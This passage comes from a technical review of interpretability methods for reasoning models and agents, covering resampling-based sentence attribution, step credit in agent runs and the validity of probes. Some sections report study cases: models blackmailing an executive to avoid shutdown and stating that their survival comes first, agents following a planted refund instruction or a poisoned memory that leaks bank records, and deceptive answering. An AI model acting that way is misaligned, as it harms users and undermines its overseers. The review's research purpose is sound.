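3. Discard the continuations from step 1 in which *T* means much the same as *S*. A small embedding model turns both sentences into vectors, and a cosine of 0.8 or more counts as the same meaning.
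4. Compare the final answers in the two sets:

importance(*S*) = *D*( *p*(answer | *T* instead of *S*) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*) )

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)), summed over the possible answers *a*. It is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as the distributions become more different.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 40 of the 100 runs from just before a sentence succeed, and 85 of the 100 from just after it. The rise is 45 percentage points, with a standard error of

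√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 points, so the true rise is probably between 33 and 57 points. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, the divergence before step 3 is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.85) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.15) ≈ 0.53. Now suppose that the model wrote an equivalent sentence anyway in 20 of the first 100 runs, and that 17 of those succeeded. Of the other 80 runs, only 23 succeeded, or 29%. Compared with its real alternatives, the sentence raised the success rate by 56 points.

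A rise of 45 points is far too large to be chance. Smaller rises need more care because testing many sentences makes false positives likely. If the success rate is about 50% and no sentence affects it, two sets of 100 runs will still differ by 14 points or more about one time in twenty. In a chain of 144 sentences, that would produce about seven false turning points. Drawing new samples for the sentences with the largest apparent effects would rule out most of these false positives.

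Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved in 25 to 75% of attempts. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. A language model sorted the sentences into eight types. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked, mattered most. Sentences that contained recalled facts or calculations mattered less, although they made up more than half of the total. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same problems.

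One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate fell steadily as the model reasoned toward 20. Then, in sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the success rate jumped.

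An older method interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it answer immediately, and identifies the sentences that change its answer. It would have missed the importance of sentence 13, because the model had only a plan at that point and would still have answered incorrectly. The method makes calculations look most important, even when an earlier plan had made them almost inevitable.

Researchers can use the same samples to link one sentence to another, by comparing how often the later sentence appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about page numbers, the model remarked that its result seemed "quite a large difference". This made each of several later checks 25 to 32 percentage points more likely, but the answer was still wrong after the checks.

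### Attention between sentences

The other two methods in *Thought Anchors* look inside the model. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that each sentence received from all sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching off the strongest 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 mostly random heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. With 256 heads switched off, the gap was small (49% against 53%), so receiver heads matter somewhat more than others but are not a bottleneck.

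For the third method, the researchers left the text unchanged but blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence shifted. This aims to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including everything the model went on to write because of it. In the binary digits problem, blocking linked the model's early doubt about 20 to two later sentences, one that identified the conflict with 19 and one that explained it.

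These methods agree about which types of sentence matter, but only weakly about which individual sentences do. This is a weaker result than the slides' claim that the methods converge on the same sentences. Across sentences, the receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the effect on later text measured by resampling. The correlation between blocking and resampling was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Sampling noise lowers these figures, and blocking puts the model in a condition that didn't occur in training. A researcher who used attention to choose which sentences to resample would miss many important ones.

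### When the model repeats a deleted thought

Resampling has a weakness that matters more in long chains. If a model drops a thought at sentence 20 and writes it again at sentence 25, the comparison at sentence 20 will show no effect, even if the thought is essential. The paper version of *Thought Branches* (2025) adds two measures to deal with this. Resilience is the number of times the researchers have to resample before the content stays away. A stricter form of importance uses only the continuations in which nothing similar to *S* ever reappears:

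importance⁺⁺(*S*) = *D*( *p*(answer | nothing like *S* from here on) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*) )

Macar and colleagues applied both to a version of the blackmail test, in which an executive is about to shut the assistant down. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and ran 100 continuations per sentence. The models often wrote that their survival came first. These sentences disappeared after one to four resamplings, fewer than for any other type of sentence, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the threat were more important.

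Some of the importance measured for plans comes from how the stricter measure selects runs. It selects them by what the model wrote later, and a run that never again mentions anything like threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. The result for survival is more reliable, because the same selection would tend to exaggerate its effect, and the researchers still found almost none. They call it a null finding and point out that it concerns text. A model might represent the threat to itself without writing about it, as the word "survival" in Sonnet 4.5's Jacobian lens readings suggests.

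### Why editing by hand can mislead

A quicker method would be to write a sentence such as "But is this ethical?" into the reasoning and see whether the model still blackmails. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling. At the same positions, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a pause. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For resampling, they sampled continuations at that point until the model produced a sentence with the desired meaning.

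The first three kinds hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The sampled sentences changed it much more and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Someone who had tried only handwritten sentences could have concluded that ethical doubt has no influence on these models. Macar and colleagues think that models treat foreign sentences as irrelevant or as not their own, and ignore or overwrite them.

The model's immediate reactions only partly fit this explanation. In the blackmail scenario, it ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of sampled ones, but it changed its plan at similar rates, after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of sampled ones. Sampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. One of them dismissed the preceding idea as speculative, which is a stronger objection than general doubt. In mathematics, the model instead ignored more of the sampled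 sentences (32.3%) than the handwritten ones (9.2%). Hand editing is therefore not always weaker, but when a handwritten sentence has no effect, that proves little unless a sentence the model could have written itself has no effect either.

### Outcomes that no single sentence decides

Some outcomes have no single deciding step. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions where the hint made the model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of the chain, and sampled 100 endings. The more sentences they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer,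 usually with no sudden jump.

They describe this as nudged reasoning, in which a hint biases many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. But any chain that ends in B should make B more likely as more of it goes into the prompt, whether or not the chain was written with a hint. Pasting in chains that reached B without a hint would show how much of the gradual rise is due to the hint.

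Measuring small effects requires a different allocation of samples. To study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, the researchers generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of "yes" by as much as 7.5 points. A note that the applicant spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points in one case. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Correlation alone would have ranked this sentence first, since almost every chain containing it ended in a refusal.

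### When a different action changes the environment

Altering a chain of thought changes only text, but altering an agent's action also changes what the agent observes next. If a researcher makes a coding agent open a different file at step 3, the agent will read different code at step 4 and may run a different test at step 5. By step 13, the two runs have different prompts and files, so activation patching has no matching baseline there. The altered runs of Aghzal and colleagues' web agent diverged within a step.

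Comparing the distributions of outcomes avoids this problem, because the two sets of runs only have to start from the same place. Copying the text is easy, but a researcher also has to restore the files, databases and running programs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should save the environment at that moment, change only the history the agent sees, and let the same agent continue. They suggest four changes:

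- repair an earlier error in the record;
- attribute the same words to a different source;
- substitute a harmless history of the same length;
- insert an error that never happened.

The second kind of change had large effects in a cited experiment. Language models corrected the same wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from their own earlier reasoning.

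A researcher who edits only the history measures the effect of what the agent is shown. If the original error also deleted a file, the repaired history would imply that the file still exists, but the saved environment would lack it. The researcher then has to return to a point before the error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether runs restored from a snapshot behave like the original run. They used 24 saved states of an environment whose tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had recorded the files but not the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too,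 every copy matched the original. The mismatch never changed the script's final score, and nobody has measured whether it would change a model's behaviour. Restored runs should be compared with the original run as well as with each other, because copies can share the same error.

### Dividing credit among an agent's steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples an agent's actions much as Bogdan and colleagues resample sentences. In one example, a support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it only carries out the previous decision. Shah's software keeps the earlier steps, resamples the action at step *k* from the same model, lets the run continue many times, and compares the outcomes with the original one.

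Shah points out a flaw in this comparison. Redrawing an irrelevant early action also redraws every later action, including the decisive one, so the irrelevant action appears to matter. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, calculates this effect for an invented chain of four steps. Each of the first three steps is a coin flip that comes out 0 or 1. The second step is a retrieval, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time. The score is the average of the retrieval and tool call values, and it is 1 in the run under study. The last column of the table adds Bogdan and colleagues' kind of comparison for the same chain.

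| Step | Outcome after redrawing it, minus actual outcome | The same, with later random numbers reused | Expected outcome just after the step, minus just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.45 |
| Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

In the first column of numbers, the irrelevant first step looks exactly as important as the retrieval. To fix this, Shah blames the latest step that still changes the outcome when redrawn, which here is the tool call. Mahale instead reuses the original random numbers for the later steps, which usually picks out the retrieval. The two rules disagreed on 52 of 60 sample runs. Mahale notes that Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while the other finds whose action made the difference.

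The before-and-after comparison also identifies the retrieval, and it doesn't require reusing random numbers, which is difficult once the texts of two runs diverge. Its values add up to the difference between the actual and average outcomes. It is the better default for most purposes.

None of these methods can credit a step at which the agent always does the same thing. Resampling the action gives the same action, so the estimated effect is zero no matter how much the outcome depends on it. A researcher can force a different action, but the agent would never have chosen that action, so forcing it carries the same risk as inserting a handwritten sentence.

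Steps can also share responsibility. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every combination of keeping or redrawing the other steps. In an invented system with two such steps and an irrelevant third, the values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Shah tested the method only on invented systems like this one, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

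*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible for the failure if any rerun succeeds. This is useful for finding a repair, but it can blame a step that didn't cause the failure. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time by luck, five corrections that have no effect still have a 67% chance of producing at least one success.

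A simpler check is to resample the final step and see whether the outcome changes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) did this for a medical agent, sampling the final diagnosis ten more times in each run after the agent had finished gathering information. The earlier steps mostly, but not entirely, determined whether the diagnosis was right. In runs where they did not, the search for the decisive step should start with the last one.

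### A benchmark for explaining agents' actions

Resampling every step takes a lot of compute, so a method that gave the same answers with less would be useful. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing such methods. It contains 1,351 runs from existing tests of agent security. The agent did its task in 409 of them, did something unsafe in 532, and refused in 410. Each run consists of components, such as a user message, a memory, or a tool call with its result. Runs average about 7 to 22 components, depending on the subset, and the longest has 97.

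Each run's label identifies one component as the primary cause of the final behaviour. Labels for some unsafe runs also list an attack chain, the components through which an attacker's influence spread, and an execution chain, the components that carried out the harm. For instance, if a planted memory causes an agent to disclose bank records, the tool calls that fetch the records are the execution chain. Language models helped to write and check the labels.

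Chen and colleagues tested two methods. Both score a component *c*ᵢ by its effect on the probability of the final behaviour *y*. The incremental method reveals the run one component at a time:

score(*c*ᵢ) = log *p*(*y* | *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ) − log *p*(*y* | *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ₋₁)

Leave-one-out deletes *c*ᵢ from the full record and measures how much the average log-probability of the tokens in *y* falls. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. For comparison, it includes a score, calculated from the published counts, for a rule that always picks the component just before the behaviour.

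| Behaviour | Always blame the previous component | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task | 29% | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 36% | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 50% | 15% | 70% |
| All | 38% | 37% | 54% |

Overall, the incremental method does no better than the simple rule. Leave-one-out does better, but mainly when the cause comes immediately before the behaviour. For unsafe actions, it found 85% of these causes but only 37% of earlier ones. For refusals, it found 95% and 45%.

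This may be because leave-one-out deletes one component but keeps everything the agent wrote and did in response, so the influence of an early cause can remain in the later text. The results for chains fit this explanation. The method's three highest-ranked components included 64 to 90% of the execution chain, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21 to 29% of the attack chain, which lies further upstream.

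A higher score would show better agreement with the labels, but the labels may not identify the real causes. They come from reading finished runs, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs allow other explanations. To confirm the causes by Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard, someone would have to rerun at least a representative sample of the runs, each without its supposed cause.

### From the influential text to the computation behind it

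Resampling identifies the text that influenced an outcome, but not the computation that produced that text. All 100 continuations from just before sentence 13 started from the same text, and therefore the same hidden states. Only the random choice of tokens led some to the decimal conversion and others elsewhere. Resampling doesn't show what in those states made the conversion likely, or how the model used the sentence once it was there.

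Interventions on hidden states could address both. For the first, a researcher would change a candidate feature at the last token before the sentence and measure how often the model still writes the plan. For the second, they would keep the sentence but replace its hidden states with those from a continuation that took the other path, then sample many endings. With an agent, each ending would start from the saved environment. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes this kind of patching between two runs of the same prompt, with generation continuing after the patch. It also includes a control that patches in a state from a correct answer to a different prompt, to test whether any correct-looking state would have the same effect.

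If an intervention changes the words the model writes next, those words alone could produce the later effect. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates effects carried by the text from those carried by the model's hidden states. After steering a model for part of a session, the researchers run the same tokens through it again without steering, which replaces the stored results from earlier positions. Any effect that remains must come through the text, and the part that disappears came through the hidden states.

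Most experiments so far, including the steering of the web agent, have measured only a single output. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) measures both the next output and the final one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers replaced the layer-20 hidden state from just before the model mentioned one candidate answer with the state from just before it mentioned another. The model then mentioned the second candidate in 70% of 397 swaps, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The state controlled the next few words, but the rest of the reasoning overrode them, so measuring only the next mention would have made the swap look successful.

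Two other attempts failed even to change the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a classifier could estimate from the last dozen reasoning tokens how settled the model's choice was. Steering those tokens towards a particular action produced that action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in a random direction, although editing the written reasoning had strong effects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on grid navigation, patching in hidden states from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching one layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, while patching all layers always did. By the time a patch takes effect at one layer, later tokens have already received information about the original grid from the layers below. Patching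 every layer prevents this, but it comes close to rewriting the prompt and reveals little about where the decision forms.

In a simpler setting, a single hidden state can sometimes be enough to produce the correct answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes inserting the hidden state from one token of a chain of thought at the end of a prompt that asks for an immediate answer. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), uses the same procedure to label every token of a chain by whether its state leads to the correct answer. Even a state from a chain that ended in a wrong answer can lead to the correct one, so the procedure could show where a solution was available before the model lost it. But the follow-up patches late layers, including the last, where a state mostly determines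 the next token. If that token was already the answer, the patch may just copy it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes closest to following a cause across an agent's steps. The researchers solved the baseline problem by building matched pairs of episodes. They patched different parts of the history and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B would issue a command to move a particular file. The effect was largest in earlier layers when they patched the rest of the observation where the relevant fact first appeared, and in the middle layers when they patched later turns. Later turns therefore carry some of the fact's influence on the action. Patching only the directions from which a probe could read the fact had little effect, so tracking the probe's score through the episode would have meant following a signal that barely influenced the command.

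## Checking that a tracked signal means what it seems to

A tracked signal may reflect information that the model hardly uses. It can also mislead because its direction changes meaning during the run, because it reflects task difficulty, or because the visible log already contains the same information. Each problem has its own check, and most of the checks use data that a tracking study has already collected.

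### Does a direction keep its meaning?

A probe applies the same weights at every step, so its curve makes sense only if the direction means the same thing throughout the run. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this assumption on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers. Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the subject of one conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. At different points in the conversation, they added a question with each possible answer and recorded the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic probe trained on generic questions scored both versions, and the researchers added up the differences:

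margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, true answer) − φ(*q*ᵢ, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. A positive margin means the probe scores true answers as more factual than false ones.

Lampinen and colleagues trained their first probe only on questions with no preceding conversation. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, the margin turned negative. They suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that marked true answers in both situations.

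The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one in which a model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it described the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for generic questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's subject. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general science.

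The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Science fiction clearly presented as a story had much less effect. The change was smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

The negative margins could mean that the direction changed its meaning, or that it always stood for what the model treats as true in its current role. Results on the generic questions favour the second explanation, because the direction still separated true from false scientific claims at the same point in the conversation. Either way, a probe trained on early turns would rate the model's false claims as factual. Retesting it on general knowledge late in the conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, so the test questions have to concern the subject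 of the run.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed the model towards "yes" on the chakra questions with no prior conversation, but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar in both settings. They studied only a few conversations, and asking a question may change the model's role, so we don't know how common such reversals are in ordinary use or in agents' runs.

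For an agent, the equivalent check is to train the probe on early steps and test it on late steps of other runs, with new labels. An AUC well below 0.5 would mean the direction has reversed. An AUC near 0.5 would mean the probe no longer works, and a second probe trained on late steps could show whether the information has moved to another direction. The researcher should also vary the prompt's format, since changing how the prompt listed the available actions made the web agent's probes much less accurate.

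### A hard task or a bad run?

A probe that gives high scores to runs that later fail may be responding to something going wrong in the run, or to the difficulty of the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from the Django software project. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A score could depend only on the task, giving 0.1 to every run of the easy one and 0.9 to every run of the hard one.

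The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the score ranks them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed and the score ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half right. The AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each task, the AUC is 0.50, so the score does not help predict which attempt will fail.

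In general,

AUC(overall) = *w* × AUC(within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × AUC(between tasks)

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task. With two tasks, *w* is 0.18. In Laguna's runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it is about 0.0007. Perfect prediction within every task would then raise the overall AUC by only about 0.0003 over guessing, so the overall figure contains almost no information about individual attempts.

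The effect is large. In 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, a score based only on how often the same model failed other attempts at the same task had an overall AUC of 0.945. A predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour over the first five turns reached 0.686 overall and 0.543 within tasks. Hidden states make this shortcut easy to take, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could use them to identify which software project the agent was working on with an AUC of up to 1.00. Keeping all runs of a task in the same data split does not remove the shortcut, because other tasks from the same project can still be in the training set.

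**Comparing attempts at the same task.** The remedy is to calculate the AUC separately for each task and average the results, weighting each task by its number of pairs. Only tasks with both outcomes count. If a model solves a task with probability *q*, then *r* attempts include at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − *q*ʳ − (1 − *q*)ʳ

If a model solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. The researcher also needs enough tasks. If every task had five successes and five failures, about 29 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.60, and about 115 would give the same chance of detecting 0.55, based on Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' formula for chance variation.

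It also helps to train the probe to compare attempts at the same problem. Bulut subtracted each mathematics problem's average hidden state before training, which removes whatever is constant across attempts at that problem. The probe was no better than chance after four tokens of reasoning, and its AUC was 0.556 after 32. In a separate analysis that fitted each problem individually, the signal came mainly from three of the 22 problems. In two of those, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

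If there is only one attempt at each task, researchers can instead test whether the signal improves on a prediction made from the question alone. Bulut predicted success on new problems with an AUC of 0.83, using features such as a human difficulty rating, the topic and the length of the question. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised the AUC to 0.85, but the test was small, and the true change could be anywhere from −0.05 to +0.17.

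Public leaderboards usually have one run per model on each task, so comparing runs of the same task means comparing different models. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted each run's outcome from its text, without using the model's identity. After 20 steps, these predictions had an overall AUC of 0.62 to 0.63, compared with 0.92 for predictions based on the share of 16 other models that had failed the same task.

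Within tasks, the predictors reached 0.60 to 0.61, while always expecting the generally weaker model to fail gave 0.72. The predictors ranked the pair correctly 68 to 69% of the time when the weaker model had failed, but only 42% of the time when the stronger model had. A predictor that could recognise a bad run should beat 50% in both cases, so these had mostly learned to recognise the models rather than bad runs. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for task difficulty and model identity, adding a predictor's score barely changed the overall AUC.

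Models are easy to recognise from their behaviour. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) described each combination of model and software by eight numbers averaged over many runs, such as the share of actions spent reading files. From these numbers they identified the right combination out of 111 in 85% of cases, although differences in the tasks may have helped. A signal that seems to track an internal state may therefore reflect which model is running. Tracking a single model avoids this problem, unless the data mix several versions, prompts or reasoning settings.

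Individual runs can still contain some signal. In a fixed set of 63,657 Llama runs, the within-task AUC of a predictor based on visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In another dataset covering 17 models, the AUC was higher for weaker models, at 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. A probe that works on a small model's crude failures may therefore fail on a better model.

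**Apparent breakthroughs.** The success rate may jump partway through a chain of thought simply because the remaining work now fits within the token limit for each continuation. Bulut compared continuing from such points with starting again, using the same total number of tokens. Of 178 combinations of problem and model, only one had a point where the existing reasoning gave a large advantage and a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens didn't usually succeed. Any search for turning points by resampling needs the same comparison.

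### What the visible log already contains

Recording hidden states takes effort and requires access to the model, so a tracked signal should be compared with what the log alone can predict. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built a strong baseline of this kind. They reduced each message in a run to a symbol for the type of activity, such as "search", "edit" or "execute". The current state is simply the last activity, so the model has one state for each activity plus a starting state. Across twelve datasets, this gave 7 to 43 states. The probability that activity *a* follows state *q* is

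*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (Σ *C*(*q*, *a*′) + *n*)

where *C* counts how often each activity followed *q* in the training runs, the sum covers all activities, and *n* is their number. A step's surprise is −log₂ *P*, so an activity with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. A classifier then used these surprises to predict failure, along with how often the agent visited each state and the lengths, timing and errors of its messages.

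| Type of task | AUC on complete runs |
|---|---|
| Telecom customer service (tau2-bench) | 0.94 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 0.90 |
| Safe or unsafe behaviour (ATBench) | 0.89 |
| Desktop use (AgentNet) | 0.89 |
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 0.80 |

On the coding runs, length alone gave 0.66. The whole state model takes about a tenth of a second or less to build and needs no access to the agent's network.

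These figures are as high as many published results for hidden-state probes, but they have the same weakness. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method, it reached 0.806 on complete coding runs, but after one turn only 0.565 overall and 0.507 within tasks.

These numbers also can't be fairly ranked against those of Silva and colleagues' probes, because the probes estimated a program's present state during the run, where repeated labels complicate the scores, while the state models predicted the final outcome from the whole log. A fair comparison needs the same runs, labels and moments. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made one on the runs from Silva and colleagues' study. Over the first ten turns, predictions from visible behaviour stayed near chance within tasks, as their hidden-state probes had, but they reached 0.656 once the runs were complete. They did not probe hidden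 states that late, so a late probe might do better.

The baseline must be trained on the same labelled examples as the probe. If a trained probe beats a language model that only reads the transcript, its advantage may come from the labelled examples rather than the hidden states. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) separates these explanations in a study of agents that leak a secret. It uses two baselines, an untrained text monitor and a text classifier trained on the same labelled calls with the secret masked. It also compares calls only within the same scenario and round, so a score that depends only on the scenario gets exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

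The choice of text classifier matters too. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model was concealing what it knew because their first-step probe predicted errors much better than their text classifier did. But that classifier used only weighted word counts and could not have detected, for example, a wrong sum. Since the hidden states are computed from the text, a careful reader of the text might also have caught the errors.

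Researchers should try simple counts of an agent's behavior before anything else. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied fixed rules to 2,500 coding runs to detect patterns such as repeated searches and skipped tests. The patterns mainly indicated that a task was difficult, and search loops were the most stable of them. If an internal "confusion" feature rises whenever an agent keeps searching, a researcher should check whether it predicts anything that the number of searches does not.

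### Information that is present and information that is used

A signal that predicts the outcome within tasks, and does so better than the log, may still have no effect on what the model does. Tests on the probe alone cannot show whether it has an effect, but they can rule out some simpler mistakes.

The most common test is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which should bring its score to about 0.5, as it did for Silva and colleagues' probes. A higher score would mean that the procedure leaks the labels. For long runs, shuffling the labels of whole runs is better than shuffling each token's label separately, which would hide the mistake of splitting one run between the training and test data. Another useful test is whether the procedure can detect a signal known to be present. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a feature that contained the outcome, and their probe scored 1.000.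 Neither test detects a task-difficulty shortcut, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to difficulty.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test whether a probe can succeed by memorising labels. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learns these random labels well, its success on the real labels is weaker evidence that the model represents the property being probed. For a coding agent, a researcher could give random labels to file names.

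**Ablation and steering.** To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it. Ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction, and steering adds to it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses these formulas:

ablation: *h*′ = *h* − [(*h* − μ) · *d*] *d*

steering: *h*′ = *h* + α Δ *d*

Here *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, μ is the average hidden state, Δ is the average distance along *d* between the two conditions, and α sets the strength. As a control, the researchers add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vector has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to *d*.

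The direction that reads a concept best may be the wrong one to steer along. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, *h*₁ = *c* + *n* and *h*₂ = *n*, where *c* is the concept and *n* is unrelated noise. The best probe calculates *h*₁ − *h*₂, which gives *c* exactly. Steering along the probe's weights would raise *h*₁ and lower *h*₂, although the concept never affects *h*₂. The average hidden states with and without the concept differ only in *h*₁. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) generalizes this argument. Steering along a probe's weights can therefore fail even if the model uses the concept, so researchers should also try steering along the difference between the averages.

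Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the features that a probe reads from those that affect the output. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split a truth probe into SAE features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the gradient connected them to the model's answer. The top 100 in the two rankings shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number from the probe's list alone and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from broken output.

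The shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the probe's own features shifted its readings about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed fewer answers. The probe's score could therefore change a lot while the model's behaviour hardly changed.

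**Staying within the normal range.** Steering has the opposite weakness, because a strong enough push can change behaviour through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, avoid this by using only values that the feature takes on ordinary inputs. One case they studied is an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model doesn't know. They took pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown one, and exchanged the feature's value between them:

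installation = (rise in behaviour when the known case receives the unknown case's value) / (natural difference)

removal = (fall in behaviour when the unknown case receives the known case's value) / (natural difference)

Suppose a model declines to answer 80% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones. If giving the feature its unknown-name value on known-name questions raises that 10% to 17%, the installation score is 7/70 = 0.1, so the feature accounts for only a tenth of the difference. A third test, rescue, disrupts the model at an earlier point, restores only the feature, and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

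Strong steering with this feature makes the model decline far more often, and earlier researchers took this as evidence of how the model detects gaps in its knowledge. When Che and Li kept the feature within its normal range, it had almost no effect. A set of 147 features for matching verbs to subjects in a small model did better on the tests, scoring highly on both sufficiency and use. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction for unknown names had a strong effect when installed but a weak one when removed, which suggests that the model had other sources for the same information.

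*Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model can recover from other tokens what a researcher has removed at one. Such backups are a particular problem in long runs. Removing a feature at a single step may have no effect even if the agent relies on it, so researchers should also remove it at every later token.

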